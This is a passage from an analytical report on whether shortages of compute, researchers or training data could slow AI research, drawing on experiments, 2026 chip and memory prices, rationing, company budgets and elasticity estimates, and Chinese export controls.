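Ho and colleagues had looked for this kind of effect in their statistics and judged it negligible. But they worked with published models, where newer methods usually came with more compute, so it was hard to separate the effects of the two. Gundlach and colleagues could run the old and new methods at the same scale, then repeat the comparison at another.

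If they are right, part of what looks like steady invention is really growth in compute. Suppose a company trains the same type of transformer every year and only adds compute. By their extrapolation, its efficiency relative to an LSTM with equal compute would rise by about 63% a year, even though the company had invented nothing. This apparent progress would stop once the company's compute stopped growing. A forecaster who had counted it as invention would overestimate how much progress researchers could make with a fixed stock of chips.

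A compute shortage would also make such methods harder to discover, because they look unimpressive in small tests. Some researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* described algorithms that work at large scale but not at small scale.

Some evidence supports the objection that developers sought such methods because they expected ever more compute. Cunningham and colleagues note that academic groups, which have few chips, already develop methods for small training runs to some extent.

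One figure in their paper supports the objection too. Between 2019 and 2026, algorithmic progress cut the training needed to match GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, by a factor of 700, or about 2.5-fold a year. The 1.5-fold annual rate that they attribute to Gundlach and colleagues for small-scale progress would have produced a factor of only about 17. Some of the difference may come from better data, which Gundlach and colleagues did not test. The weight-decay result also supports the objection, since researchers found a large gain from fixed data once they had a reason to look for it.

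The extrapolation is also fragile. Training a model with 29 million parameters on 20 tokens per parameter takes about 10^17 FLOP, roughly 100,000 times less than the scale to which Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves. They tuned the LSTMs as well as they could, but researchers know less about scaling LSTMs than transformers, and better settings might narrow the gap between the two. However, the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the progress when Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the curves' slopes by 25% in either direction.

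### Trials that vary staff and compute

No comparable experiment exists for skilled labour. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) proposed giving researchers random compute budgets and measuring how much innovation each achieves. Their estimates of the returns to AI research fell on both sides of 1 when they left out experiment compute. When they included it using a Cobb–Douglas function, with compute's share at two thirds, every estimate fell to a third of its previous value and was below 1.

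Cunningham and colleagues propose a trial that would vary staff as well as compute, and they suggest two cheaper versions. A company could use AI agents in place of the extra staff, or ask its managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The survey would be quick, but managers would be guessing about teams they have never run.

The size of the change strongly affects how many teams an experiment needs. With the CES function and equal weights on the two inputs, doubling a team's labour alone would raise its output by 8% if σ is 0.1, which is close to perfect complements. The increase would be 38% at the value that Epoch AI borrowed from manufacturing (ρ = −0.4), and 41% if ρ is 0, the top of Davidson's range. If the output of otherwise similar teams varies with a standard deviation of about 50%, telling 8% from 38% by the usual statistical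 standards would take about 65 teams in each group, and telling 38% from 41% would take about 7,000. If the company multiplied labour by ten instead, about 60 teams in each group would be enough to distinguish the last two cases.

A company could give randomly chosen teams ten times as many AI agents, though hardly any could give them ten times the staff. It would have to count the agents' inference compute separately from the compute for experiments, or it would be changing both inputs at once. The result would describe AI labour, which may not replace human researchers in every task.

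No AI company appears to have published a trial of this kind. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues still listed it among the studies they wanted to see. METR's study of agents that speed up the training of NanoGPT is a partial substitute, because it compares the returns to spending on agents and on people. METR estimated from interviews that a 1% speed-up costs about $2,500 in human labour. But it combined the cost of running the agents with the cost of their experiments, so the study cannot show whether the agents' progress levelled off for lack of ideas or lack of chips.

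*TasteVal* (2026) compares AI systems with human experts at choosing experiments, while a separate coding agent writes and runs them. Each run gets the same compute, one H100 for 40 GPU-hours, so differences in the results come mainly from the quality of the choices. Repeating the test with different budgets would show how far good judgement can make up for limited compute, at least on small problems.

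### From small models to the frontier

Most of these experiments trained models with thousands or millions of times less compute than frontier models use. The largest training run in the 2023 study of repeated text took about 9 × 10^21 FLOP, and Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 is over 50,000 times that. The experiments also mainly covered pretraining, so they provide little evidence about a shortage of reinforcement learning tasks or about the compute that reinforcement learning takes.

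Developers have drawn wrong conclusions from small runs before. In 2020, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* advised them to increase data more slowly than model size. Later researchers traced the mistake partly to the small size of the models in the experiments. Following the advice wasted almost no compute at those sizes, but Gundlach and colleagues calculate that at 2023 scale it would have taken 3.7 times as much compute as necessary.

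Frontier models also differ from the test models in design. DeepSeek's latest model, for example, uses only some of its parameters at a time. Chai and Xiong's formula gives about 6 passes before repeated text loses half its value for this model if all parameters are counted, and about 13 if only the active ones are. Their experiments did not include this type of model, so they don't show which figure is closer.

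Ho and Whitfill point out that testing whether a method works at frontier scale takes a frontier training run, which only a few companies can afford. Those companies have little reason to do such a run just for measurement. A run that used half the usual text twice would cost as much as an ordinary one and probably produce a slightly worse model.

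## Prices and rationing as signs of scarcity

Companies rent and buy AI chips every day, so prices can show a shortage within weeks, without an experiment or a count of the world's chips. Prices are also the most direct evidence of the cost threshold, because that threshold is defined by a rising price. But "the price of compute" can mean the rent on a particular chip, the cost of a given amount of computation, or the fee for using a model, and in 2026 these moved in different directions.

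### How to read a chip's rent

The safest comparison follows one type of chip over time. Newer chips do more work per dollar, so an old chip normally gets cheaper to rent every year. *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, by the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that one-year H100 contracts cost $2.70–3.40 per chip-hour in the first half of 2023 and $1.45–1.95 in October 2025. Based on the midpoints of these ranges, the rent fell by about 21% a year, so even a flat rent would have been a sign of scarcity.

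Comparing different chips requires an adjustment for performance. Someone who rents a chip to run a model cares about the cost of the model's output:

cost per million tokens = 1,000,000 × hourly rent / (3,600 × tokens per second)

If a chip rents for $3 an hour and generates 1,000 tokens per second, a million tokens cost about $0.83. If the rent rises by 60% but a newer chip or better software doubles the speed, the cost falls to about $0.67. Real gains in speed can be much larger. SemiAnalysis' *AI value capture* puts the output of Nvidia's Blackwell chips on frontier workloads in 2026 at 30 times that of Hopper chips, the previous generation, a year earlier.

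Chip rents can rise while AI services get cheaper. Observer's *Even Nvidia's Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang's Rubin Chips* (2026) reports that Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors in November 2026 that token prices had fallen nearly 60% since May, although rents for Nvidia's chips had risen. On 1 December, S&P Global Energy began publishing daily US chip rents both per hour and per million output tokens.

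How well rental prices indicate scarcity also depends on the length of the contract. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) divides the market into three parts. Short-term rentals mostly use leftover capacity. Contracts of three months to three years serve start-ups, smaller developers and big buyers who need extra chips. Large developers rent huge clusters for four or five years. SemiAnalysis considers one-year contracts the most sensitive sign of a shortage. Prices on longer contracts also depend on what buyers and sellers expect, so if short-term rents jump and five-year rents don't, both sides probably expect the shortage to pass.

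Advertised prices are less reliable than transaction prices. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October 2026 an index of transactions put the H100 rental price at $2.74 an hour, while the median of 36 advertised rates was $3.53.

### Chip rents up to December 2026

The long fall in H100 rents ended in October 2025. By October 2026, a one-year contract cost 60% more than it had a year earlier, according to *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*, a Wall Street Journal article in Hindustan Times that cites SemiAnalysis. That implies a rent of about $2.72, twice what it would have been if the earlier decline had continued (about $1.35), but still less than in early 2023.

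Rental prices for newer chips rose faster. Hindustan Times' *AI Is Using So Much Energy That Computing Firepower Is Running Out* cites figures from the data provider Ornn, which show the price of an hour on a Blackwell chip rising from $2.75 to $4.08 in the two months to April. Ornn's price for the B200, a Blackwell chip, reached a record $6.11 on 30 May and then slipped. In June, TechNews' *輝達 B200 租賃報價回落* (2026) reported that traders on the prediction market Kalshi doubted it would return to that level. By late November, even the older H200 was renting for $6.53 an hour, according to Ornn.

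| Chip | Index | Earlier rent | Later rent | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, one-year contract | SemiAnalysis | $1.70, October 2025 | $2.35, March 2026 | +38% |
| Blackwell, short-term | Ornn | $2.75, February 2026 | $4.08, April 2026 | +48% |
| B300 | Liquid Compute | $4.55, November 2025 | $7.72, end of October 2026 | +70% |
| B300 | Liquid Compute | $7.72, end of October 2026 | $7.19, late November 2026 | −7% |

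Between January and October, rents rose 160% for the H200, 120% for the B200 and 35% for the H100, and even the six-year-old A100 became more expensive, according to Andreessen Horowitz figures reported by Asianet Newsable. The investment firm also compared rents with a benchmark in which a chip loses value evenly over six years, and every chip it tracked rented for 9–143% more than the benchmark. The H200 has the same processor as the H100 and differs mainly in having more and faster memory. Its larger rent increase may therefore reflect demand for memory, which large models need when they serve many users at once.

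Second-hand prices rose as well. TrendForce, a market research firm, relayed a Chinese report of an H200 system that cost 2.45 million yuan in February 2025 and was worth 3 million after more than a year of use.

In November some rents fell for the first time in months. SemiAnalysis found that contract rents for the B300 and the related GB300 dropped 10% that month, according to IBTimes UK's *'Actually Online Right Now'*. One executive told The Information that multiyear rents for some advanced chips had fallen 30–40% within weeks, and another had just signed leases of three to five years at up to 20% below October's average. Ornn's short-term rent for the B200 fell only 8.8% between 8 and 24 November, according to the summary of The Information's report in NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天？*. If long-term rents fell further than short-term ones, renters had become less worried about shortages in the coming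 years, even though chips were still scarce. But two executives' accounts are weak evidence about a market in which most contracts are private.

Part of the fall came from a change in who could rent the chips. A new US rule restricted Chinese companies' access to advanced chips in overseas data centres, and Asian providers who had been counting on Chinese customers tried to rent their spare capacity to American ones, according to The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* (2026). The rule lowered rents without increasing the world's supply of chips. The market was already divided between China and elsewhere, so no single price can measure scarcity in both places. In October a B300 system that sold for about $600,000 elsewhere reportedly cost 18.5 million yuan in China, about 4.6 times as much, according to ITHome's *英伟达披露 GPU 租赁价格上涨*.

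According to a TechCrunch analysis described in World Journal's *AI開發商後悔租借太多算力 開始轉售彌補損失*, the main indexes still looked fairly stable at the start of December. TechCrunch also warned that the indexes get most of their data from neoclouds, companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, and little from the giant cloud companies that dominate demand. Even after falling, the B300's rental price was 58% higher than a year before.

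### Memory prices

Memory prices rose far more than chip rents. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* reports that the contract price of a common memory chip, the 16-gigabit DDR5, rose from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026. DDR5 is a type of DRAM, the working memory of computers, and HBM is a stacked form of DRAM. Worldwide DRAM revenue in the third quarter was almost $200 billion, 369% higher than a year earlier, while the quantity shipped rose by only about 4%.

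At these prices, a company can spend much more on data centres without getting much more compute. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) forecast in August that capital spending by the largest cloud companies would grow 50% in 2027, and that memory's share of it would rise from 47% to 68%. If the forecast is right, for every $100 these companies spend in 2026, $53 goes to things other than memory. In 2027 they would spend $150, but memory would take $102 of it, leaving $48 for everything else, about 9% less than in 2026.

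By late 2026 memory prices had become harder to interpret. UDN's *TrendForce：北美CSP追加訂單驅動 第3季DRAM產業營收季增24.5%* (2026) reports that TrendForce expected contract prices for ordinary DRAM to rise another 10–15% in the fourth quarter, but that long-term agreements capped the price of nearly half of all purchases. If the capped prices did not rise, the others would have to rise by 20–30% to produce that average. A slower increase in the average price can therefore hide a worsening shortage for buyers without such agreements.

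Han (2026), in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%*, describes price growth slowing sharply while manufacturers restricted shipments. Han's industry sources expected supply from the leading manufacturers to shrink by 30–50% for two or three quarters, but TrendForce expected shipments to keep growing. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless Han's sources mean the memory available to particular customers.

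Forecasts changed quickly too. On 6 November TrendForce expected price rises to accelerate in early 2027. By 18 November it expected quarterly rises to slow to 5–10% in the first quarter and 0–5% by the end of the year, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). These quarterly rises would still compound to 8–31% over 2027. Late in November TrendForce forecast that prices would start falling in 2028, or in the last quarter of 2027 if orders weakened more than it expected, as UDN's *需求能見度低、供應鏈轉趨保守 集邦估DRAM合約價明年Q4反轉向下* (2026) reports.

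### Rationing

When sellers hold prices steady during a shortage, customers face limits and waiting lists instead. Providers of short-term rentals usually post fixed prices and seldom change them, so SemiAnalysis considers the share of chips in use a better indicator of scarcity than the price. In its H100 data, short-term rentals were sold out from February to April 2026, but the firm's composite index, which draws on prices from many kinds of seller, stayed between $2.80 and $2.83 from January to March. The midpoint price for one-year contracts rose by about a third over the same period.

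During such a shortage, a more useful figure is the shadow price, which is what a customer would pay for one more chip-hour. It can sometimes be observed. When half the providers SemiAnalysis asked had no H100s or H200s left, even for an order of 64 chips, some customers were competing to pay Amazon $14 an hour for a B200. That was more than three times Ornn's April price for a Blackwell chip.

Sellers also raised the price in ways that hourly rents don't fully capture. Toward the end of 2025 CoreWeave, a large neocloud, increased its prices by more than 20% and began asking smaller customers to commit for three years instead of one. By October cloud providers often wanted as much as 30% of a multiyear contract upfront, and some required start-ups to find a guarantor. SemiAnalysis' *How to price a GPU loan* (2026) found in July that only a few neoclouds still offered one-year rentals, sometimes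 demanding full payment in advance. A start-up that pays for a year at signing, instead of monthly, pays about six months early on average. If its funding costs 20% a year, that adds about 10% to the real price. The risk that it won't need the chips can add far more.

AI companies in turn rationed their own customers' usage. In late March Anthropic limited how many tokens users could use during peak hours on weekdays. Its service for software developers was available 98.95% of the time over the 90 days to 8 April, which means almost 23 hours of outages, compared with the 13 minutes allowed by the usual standard of 99.99%. GitHub put new limits on its coding assistant on 10 April, citing rapid growth and heavy use, and the coding company Windsurf introduced daily and weekly quotas, according to The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute* (2026). Higher prices could also have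 reduced demand, but the companies were competing fiercely for users and did not want to drive them away.

OpenAI scrapped Sora, its video-generation app, partly to free compute for coding and business products. Sarah Friar, the company's chief financial officer, said it was leaving some projects aside because it lacked compute. These decisions are stronger evidence of a shortage at a leading developer than usage limits are, because the company gave up something it had already built. But compute was only part of the reason for closing Sora, and a company can also close a product because its results are disappointing.

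Rationing inside companies is the hardest kind to observe because it leaves no public price. Google's researchers disagreed sharply over which projects deserved compute, and its co-founder Sergey Brin sometimes overrode the formal process to move chips to work he thought important. People familiar with the matter told the Wall Street Journal that Demis Hassabis, who led Google's AI laboratory DeepMind until August, was frustrated by how little compute went to long-term research. If such accounts are typical, a compute shortage first affects experiments whose benefits are years away, and its effect on progress will appear late.

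### Researchers' pay

Pay can reveal a shortage of skilled labour in a similar way, but the best-known figures come from individual deals. In 2024 Google paid $2.7 billion to bring back Noam Shazeer, an AI researcher who had left to found his own company. In June 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. That summer the New York Times reported that Meta had hired a 24-year-old researcher for about $250 million over four years.

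These sums do not show a trend, because each is for a different person and can include shares, a licence to a start-up's technology and the benefit of keeping someone away from a rival. A series comparable to H100 rental prices would track total pay for the same job and level of experience. US visa records provide part of this, because employers must state the salary, but they omit the shares that make up much of a senior researcher's income.

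Even good data on pay would need careful interpretation, because pay depends on how much compute each researcher controls. Suppose a researcher directs experiments that use $5 million of compute a year, and a better researcher would get 20% more value from it. The company could afford to pay the better researcher up to $1 million more a year. If the compute budget doubles, so does that premium, so pay can rise sharply without any fall in the supply of talent. Average pay could also hide opposite trends if AI agents replace junior engineers while making people with good research judgement more valuable.

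Less than two years after Shazeer returned to Google, he told one of his teams that the company had cut the team's compute in favour of another project, and shortly afterwards he left for OpenAI. Access to chips is part of what a company offers its researchers, so a company with too few chips may have to pay researchers more to stay.

### What developers pay for data

Most of the text that developers train on comes from the public web, and they usually pay only to collect and filter it. Its price therefore can't show that the supply is running low. Signs of scarcity have to come from the things developers buy to supplement or replace it.

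News reports give some prices for licensed text. In 2024 Reuters reported that Google would pay the discussion site Reddit about $60 million a year, and the Wall Street Journal put OpenAI's agreement with the publisher News Corp at more than $250 million over five years. Such deals can also cover the right to display the material to users, and they reduce the risk of a lawsuit, so the price of the training data alone is unknown.

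In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book, to settle a lawsuit over pirated copies, which gives a rough price for training text. If a book has 100,000 words, the rate is a little over two cents a token, and a training set of 30 trillion tokens would cost nearly $700 billion. The settlement was compensation for past copying, and a willing seller might have accepted much less. But even at a hundredth of that rate, buying text on the scale that developers now take from the web would cost nearly $7 billion.

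The price of expert-written data is closer to a wage. Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to write and grade material for AI developers, said in 2025 that it paid these professionals more than $85 an hour on average. An increase in that average might mean that experts had become scarcer, or that developers had switched from graduates to more highly paid experts, such as surgeons.

Reinforcement-learning tasks are even harder to price. In September 2025 The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on practice environments over the following year, but total spending can rise because developers buy more tasks or because each task costs more. Tracking the price of the same task over time, as one would for a chip, doesn't work either, because a task loses its training value once models can reliably solve it. A more useful series would track the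 cost of a new, reliably graded task that the best current models fail about half the time. This series would be more consistent over time than any of the figures above, and a steady rise would suggest that the supply of useful tasks was tightening.

### Other explanations for high prices

Demand for running models may have raised chip rents more than demand for training them. OpenAI's service for developers processed 6 billion tokens a minute in October 2025 and 15 billion in late March 2026, and SemiAnalysis attributed much of the rise in rents to AI agents and image and video generation. The same chips can often do either job, so customer demand also makes training more expensive, but it brings in revenue to pay for the chips. Anthropic's annualised revenue grew from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $30 billion in April 2026. Even if the price of all its compute had risen 48%, as it did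 for short-term Blackwell rentals, the same share of revenue would have bought about 2.3 times as much compute. Training can therefore expand rapidly while rents rise, provided the chips are available.

Suppliers' market power could also keep prices high. Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of its products, was about 75% in the autumn of 2026. That was slightly lower than in the previous quarter, and Nvidia expected 71–72% in the next, so a growing margin does not explain that year's rise in chip rents. Much of the gain from higher rents went to companies that already owned chips. When customers renewed multiyear rentals of Hopper chips, some agreed to pay up to twice the original rate, according to Kress.

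Market power is a more plausible explanation in memory, where a few companies make about 90% of the world's supply. Micron, one of them, reported a gross margin of 86.8%. A high margin alone doesn't show whether manufacturers are deliberately limiting output or can't make more, since a seller with a full factory can also charge whatever the keenest buyer will pay. Telling the two apart requires knowing whether the factories are producing all they can. Developers pay the same either way, but manufacturers could stop limiting output within months, whereas a new factory takes years.

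Fear of a shortage can also push up prices. Some companies signed contracts for more compute than they needed, and those with short-term rentals refused to give them up. Neoclouds hurried to order hardware before it became more expensive. This behaviour raises prices above what current use would justify, and the surplus returns to the market when confidence weakens. World Journal reports that by early December some AI developers were trying to resell compute they regretted renting. At a trading event for chip contracts, 59% of participants were sellers and 23% were buyers. That may have marked a turning point, or the event may just have attracted people who wanted to sell.

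Chip rents depend partly on how much people will spend on AI services. In the spring SemiAnalysis argued that AI tools returned five to ten times their cost, so rents could rise a long way before they deterred customers. In December, however, TechCrunch cited data from the payments company Ramp and from OpenRouter, which routes requests to many models. The data suggested that total spending on AI had stalled because use had not grown enough to make up for cheaper tokens. If that continues, rents could fall even though the amount of computation keeps growing.

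Rents can also exaggerate the shortage that the largest developers face. If a developer has 90% of its chips on old contracts at $2 an hour and rents the rest at $4, its average cost is $2.20, only 10% higher than before the price doubled. A start-up without old contracts pays the full $4. One start-up backed by the investment firm Y Combinator needed 120 chips for two months in 2025 and couldn't find a suitable contract. The average cost affects whether a developer can afford its existing work, but each additional chip costs $4 an hour, so even a well-supplied company has to weigh its next expansion at the new price.

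By November the pattern may have reversed. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX uses chips and also rents them to rivals, said that rents were falling for blocks of fewer than about 5,000 chips but rising significantly for large blocks with fast networking, the kind frontier training needs. Musk profits when large blocks are expensive, but Sen's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates* reports that SpaceX did cut its own rates for small Blackwell clusters by 20–35%. Sen also cites a SemiAnalysis report that Anthropic would not renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s. That could mean Anthropic needed less compute or preferred newer chips, though Musk had said the previous week that Anthropic might want another 10 gigawatts.

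The largest developers sometimes failed to get the chips they wanted. Anthropic's chief executive spoke to Meta about obtaining compute, but Meta decided against it for the time being. In May Anthropic agreed to lease more than 300 megawatts of capacity from SpaceX as part of a deal worth up to $45 billion, even though Musk had previously criticised Anthropic. The disputes at Google are weaker evidence of scarcity, because researchers will argue over any fixed budget, and Google's parent company was planning to invest up to $200 billion that year.

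## Evidence from company spending and export controls

Company accounts show how AI developers divide their money between compute and people. Economists can use that division to estimate how much each contributes to research and how easily one replaces the other. US export controls also provide evidence, because they limit how many advanced chips Chinese developers can buy.

### What a research budget shows

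Suppose a company spends $70 million a year on research compute and $30 million on researchers. If it spends the money well, the last dollar on compute adds as much research as the last dollar on staff, because otherwise it would gain by moving money from one to the other. An extra 1% of compute costs $0.7 million and an extra 1% of staff costs $0.3 million, so the extra compute adds 7/3 times as much research. If 1% more of both raises research effort by 1%, compute contributes 0.7 percentage points of that increase and staff 0.3. Cunningham and colleagues derive the general rule that when a company minimises its costs, an input's share of spending equals the elasticity of output to that input.

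The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai published enough detail to roughly compare their spending on compute and staff. According to Epoch AI, MiniMax spent $142 million on R&D compute and $48 million on staff in the first nine months of 2025. Z.ai spent $183 million on R&D compute and $72 million on staff in the first half of that year. Compute made up 75% of the combined amount at MiniMax and 72% at Z.ai, so 1% more compute would add roughly three quarters of a percent to research effort. The staff figures cover each company's entire workforce. If only half of staff spending went to research, compute's share would be about 85%.

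The rule fails when a company can't buy as much compute as it wants at the going price. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that Anthropic told investors customer demand had consistently exceeded its compute. In the first half of 2026 it earned almost $7 of revenue for every dollar it spent serving customers. Yet it put at least 66% of its compute spending into training, research and internal use, presumably because its managers thought compute was worth far more there than it cost. In the example above, if compute is worth twice its price to the company, its elasticity is 140/170, or 82%, instead of 70%. The managers may also be wrong about what compute is worth, in which case the budget reflects only their beliefs about its value.

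A spending share also indicates only the effects of small changes to the present mix of inputs. It cannot show whether a shortage of compute would hold back a company with ten times as many researchers, which depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution in the production function.

### Estimating σ from changing prices

To estimate σ, economists look at what companies do when one input becomes cheaper relative to the other. If compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages and σ is 0.7, a cost-minimising company will use five times as much compute per researcher, and its compute spending will fall by half relative to its wage bill. If σ is 2, it will use a hundred times as much compute per researcher, and its compute spending will rise tenfold relative to wages. In general:

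ln(K/L) = σ × ln(w/r) + constant

K is research compute, L is staff, w is the wage and r is the price of compute. On a graph of ln(K/L) against ln(w/r), the slope of the line is σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and staff.

Whitfill and Wu fitted this equation to data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and 11 were for DeepMind. Each company had its own constant, so lasting differences between companies did not affect the result. They estimated σ at 2.58, with a standard error of 0.66 after allowing for errors in the data. At that value, compute and labour are strong substitutes, and a shortage of compute would not stop a software intelligence explosion.

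They then replaced raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, which is proportional to research compute divided by training compute, T, if researchers do not get better at extrapolating from small runs. The equation becomes:

ln(K/L) = σ × ln(w/r) + (1 − σ) × ln T + constant

This time the estimate of σ was −0.10, with a standard error of 0.42. σ cannot be negative in the model, but the estimate is not statistically distinguishable from zero, the value at which experiments and labour are perfect complements. It is also just compatible with 0.7, the value that Epoch AI borrowed from manufacturing.

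### Why the two estimates disagree

Both estimates start from the fact that companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on compute, but one measures compute in units of computation and the other in near-frontier experiments. The price of a unit of computation fell sharply relative to wages, so the growing share suggests that compute can substitute for labour. However, training runs grew faster than the price of compute fell, so each near-frontier experiment became more expensive relative to wages, and the growing share spent on experiments suggests that they are hard to replace.

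Suppose, for example, that compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, research compute per employee grows 100-fold, and the compute used in each training run grows 1,000-fold. If we measure raw compute, a tenfold fall in price led to a hundredfold rise in use, so σ is 2. If we instead count experiments, and these grow in step with training runs, each one costs 100 times as much relative to wages and the company runs a tenth as many per employee, so σ is 0.5.

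Whitfill and Wu give one reason to doubt the first version. If raw compute were the right measure, adding the size of training runs to the equation should not have changed σ, but σ fell from 2.58 to −0.10. This is evidence against the high estimate, though both estimates could be wrong, and the high one rests on better data.

### The missing split between research and training

No developer publishes a long record of its research compute, so Whitfill and Wu estimated it. They took Epoch AI's figures for training compute and assumed that research compute was a third as large at every company and in every year. They took the ratio from a report by The Information about OpenAI's spending in 2024.

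The version based on experiments depends heavily on this assumption. If research compute is always a third of training compute, the number of near-frontier experiments never changes. The left side of the equation is then ln T minus ln L, apart from a constant, and since ln T is also on the right, only staff numbers are left to explain. An estimate of −0.10 therefore means that, for training runs of a given size, companies had about 0.1% more staff when wages were 1% higher relative to the price of compute. The equation accounts for 98% of the variation largely because ln T is on both sides. Whitfill and Wu warn that this estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio of research compute to training compute has changed much.

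The ratio is doubtful even for OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI cites reports that the company spent $3 billion on training compute that year and recorded $1 billion for research compute, which was one part of a cost it was spreading over several years. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how it distinguishes the two categories. Epoch AI guessed that OpenAI was spreading the research cost over two years, which would make it $2 billion for 2024, and combined the two categories into $5 billion of R&D compute. Final training runs took about 10% of that, so research and experiments cost about nine times as much as final training, whereas the reported figures put research at a third of training.

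If research compute had been nine times training compute in every year, correcting the mistake would change only the constant, not σ. A ratio that changed over time would be more serious, because it would shift the two estimates of σ in opposite directions. In the invented example, if research compute actually grew three times as much as assumed, the estimates would move further apart, to 2.5 and 0.3. If it grew only a tenth as much as assumed, both would be exactly 1.

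GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5 while OpenAI's R&D compute spending was rising, which is some evidence that the ratio changes. This happened after the period Whitfill and Wu studied, but there is little reason to think the ratio was steady over the previous decade, when these companies moved from building systems that played board games to selling chatbots.

Their other data are patchy too. The staff figures include people in operations and sales. The researchers took wages from company accounts for DeepMind up to 2023 and for OpenAI from 2016 to 2018, and filled the gaps from job advertisements, salary websites, visa records and news reports. To estimate compute prices, they had to guess which chips each company was using. When a company released no major model in a year, the researchers reused its training compute figure from the previous year.

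They repeated the analysis in several ways, with these results:

| Version of the analysis | σ for raw compute | σ for experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards only | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Using local wages to isolate price changes | 2.77 | 0.13 |

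A general advance in AI research could have raised both wages and the amount of compute each researcher could use, so the two could have risen together even if companies were not responding to prices. To address this, the last row uses only the wage differences explained by local pay for skilled workers. Local pay affects the wages an AI company has to offer, but probably has little direct effect on how it does research. The estimate changed little with this restriction.

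Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout, but a σ of 0.89 is on the other side of 1. It is not statistically distinguishable from 1, and is close enough that it might be a long time before compute holds research back. With equal weights on the two inputs, unlimited labour could still speed up research about 300-fold. The case for strong substitution therefore depends on how one prices compute. Evidence that the inputs are near-perfect complements relies on an untested assumption about experiments.

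### Staff and compute budgets in 2026

Anthropic's preparations for a stock market listing produced better figures than Whitfill and Wu had. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by thezvi, reports that the company had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that its revenue per employee rose from $1.4 million to $6.6 million in a year. Together with its reported revenue, this implies that Anthropic had roughly 1,800–2,100 employees a year earlier, so its staff grew 2.5–3-fold. That is near the top of the 2–3-fold annual range that Whitfill and Wu found for Anthropic and OpenAI between 2022 and 2024.

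Anthropic's compute budget grew faster than its headcount. It spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, up from $2.33 billion a year before. The part for training, research and internal use rose about fivefold, from at least $1.2 billion to at least $5.9 billion, so R&D compute spending per employee nearly doubled. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter. That is more than the $7.33 billion that Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* gives for all of 2025, and far more than the $433 million Anthropic spent in 2023. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI.

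Weighting each input by its share of the company's spending combines such growth rates into one figure for research effort. Suppose staff grow 2.5-fold a year, research compute grows 3.3-fold (as the world's stock of chips does), and compute takes three quarters of the budget. Research effort then grows by a factor of e^(0.25 × ln 2.5 + 0.75 × ln 3.3), or about 3.1, each year. With equal shares, the factor would be 2.9. Both are close to the tripling that Cunningham and colleagues assumed in calculating their 15% threshold for self-sustaining progress.

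The calculation leaves out AI systems that do research work, and this omission is becoming serious. In July 2026, OpenAI reported a 100-fold rise in the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference. That share must have started at 1% or less, since it cannot exceed 100%. If it had reached 10% by the time of the report, it started at 0.1%. OpenAI did not publish the share itself, so the figure shows a rapid shift towards AI labour but not how much of the budget now goes to it.

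This spending also makes it harder to separate labour from compute, as the regression requires. For a company that spends $50 million on experiments, $30 million on staff and $20 million on running AI programmers, compute's share is 70% if the AI programmers count as compute and 50% if they count as labour. Whitfill and Wu could ignore the problem because AI did little research work before 2025. To repeat their study with 2026 data, researchers would need companies to report this spending separately. Anthropic does not do so in its filing, where it describes its compute as one shared pool for all its work.

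### Chinese developers under export controls

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. These controls resemble a natural experiment on bottlenecks, because they limited one input, compute, for reasons that had little to do with the skill of the affected researchers. If compute is hard to replace, Chinese developers should have fallen behind.

Chinese AI companies have much less compute than American ones. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Huawei's AI data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has only about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2. Yet the best Chinese models have stayed a fairly steady distance behind the best American ones on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). DeepSeek trained R1,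 its first major reasoning model, with about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. That is perhaps a tenth of what OpenAI used for its earlier reasoning model o1, though the figure for o1 is a guess.

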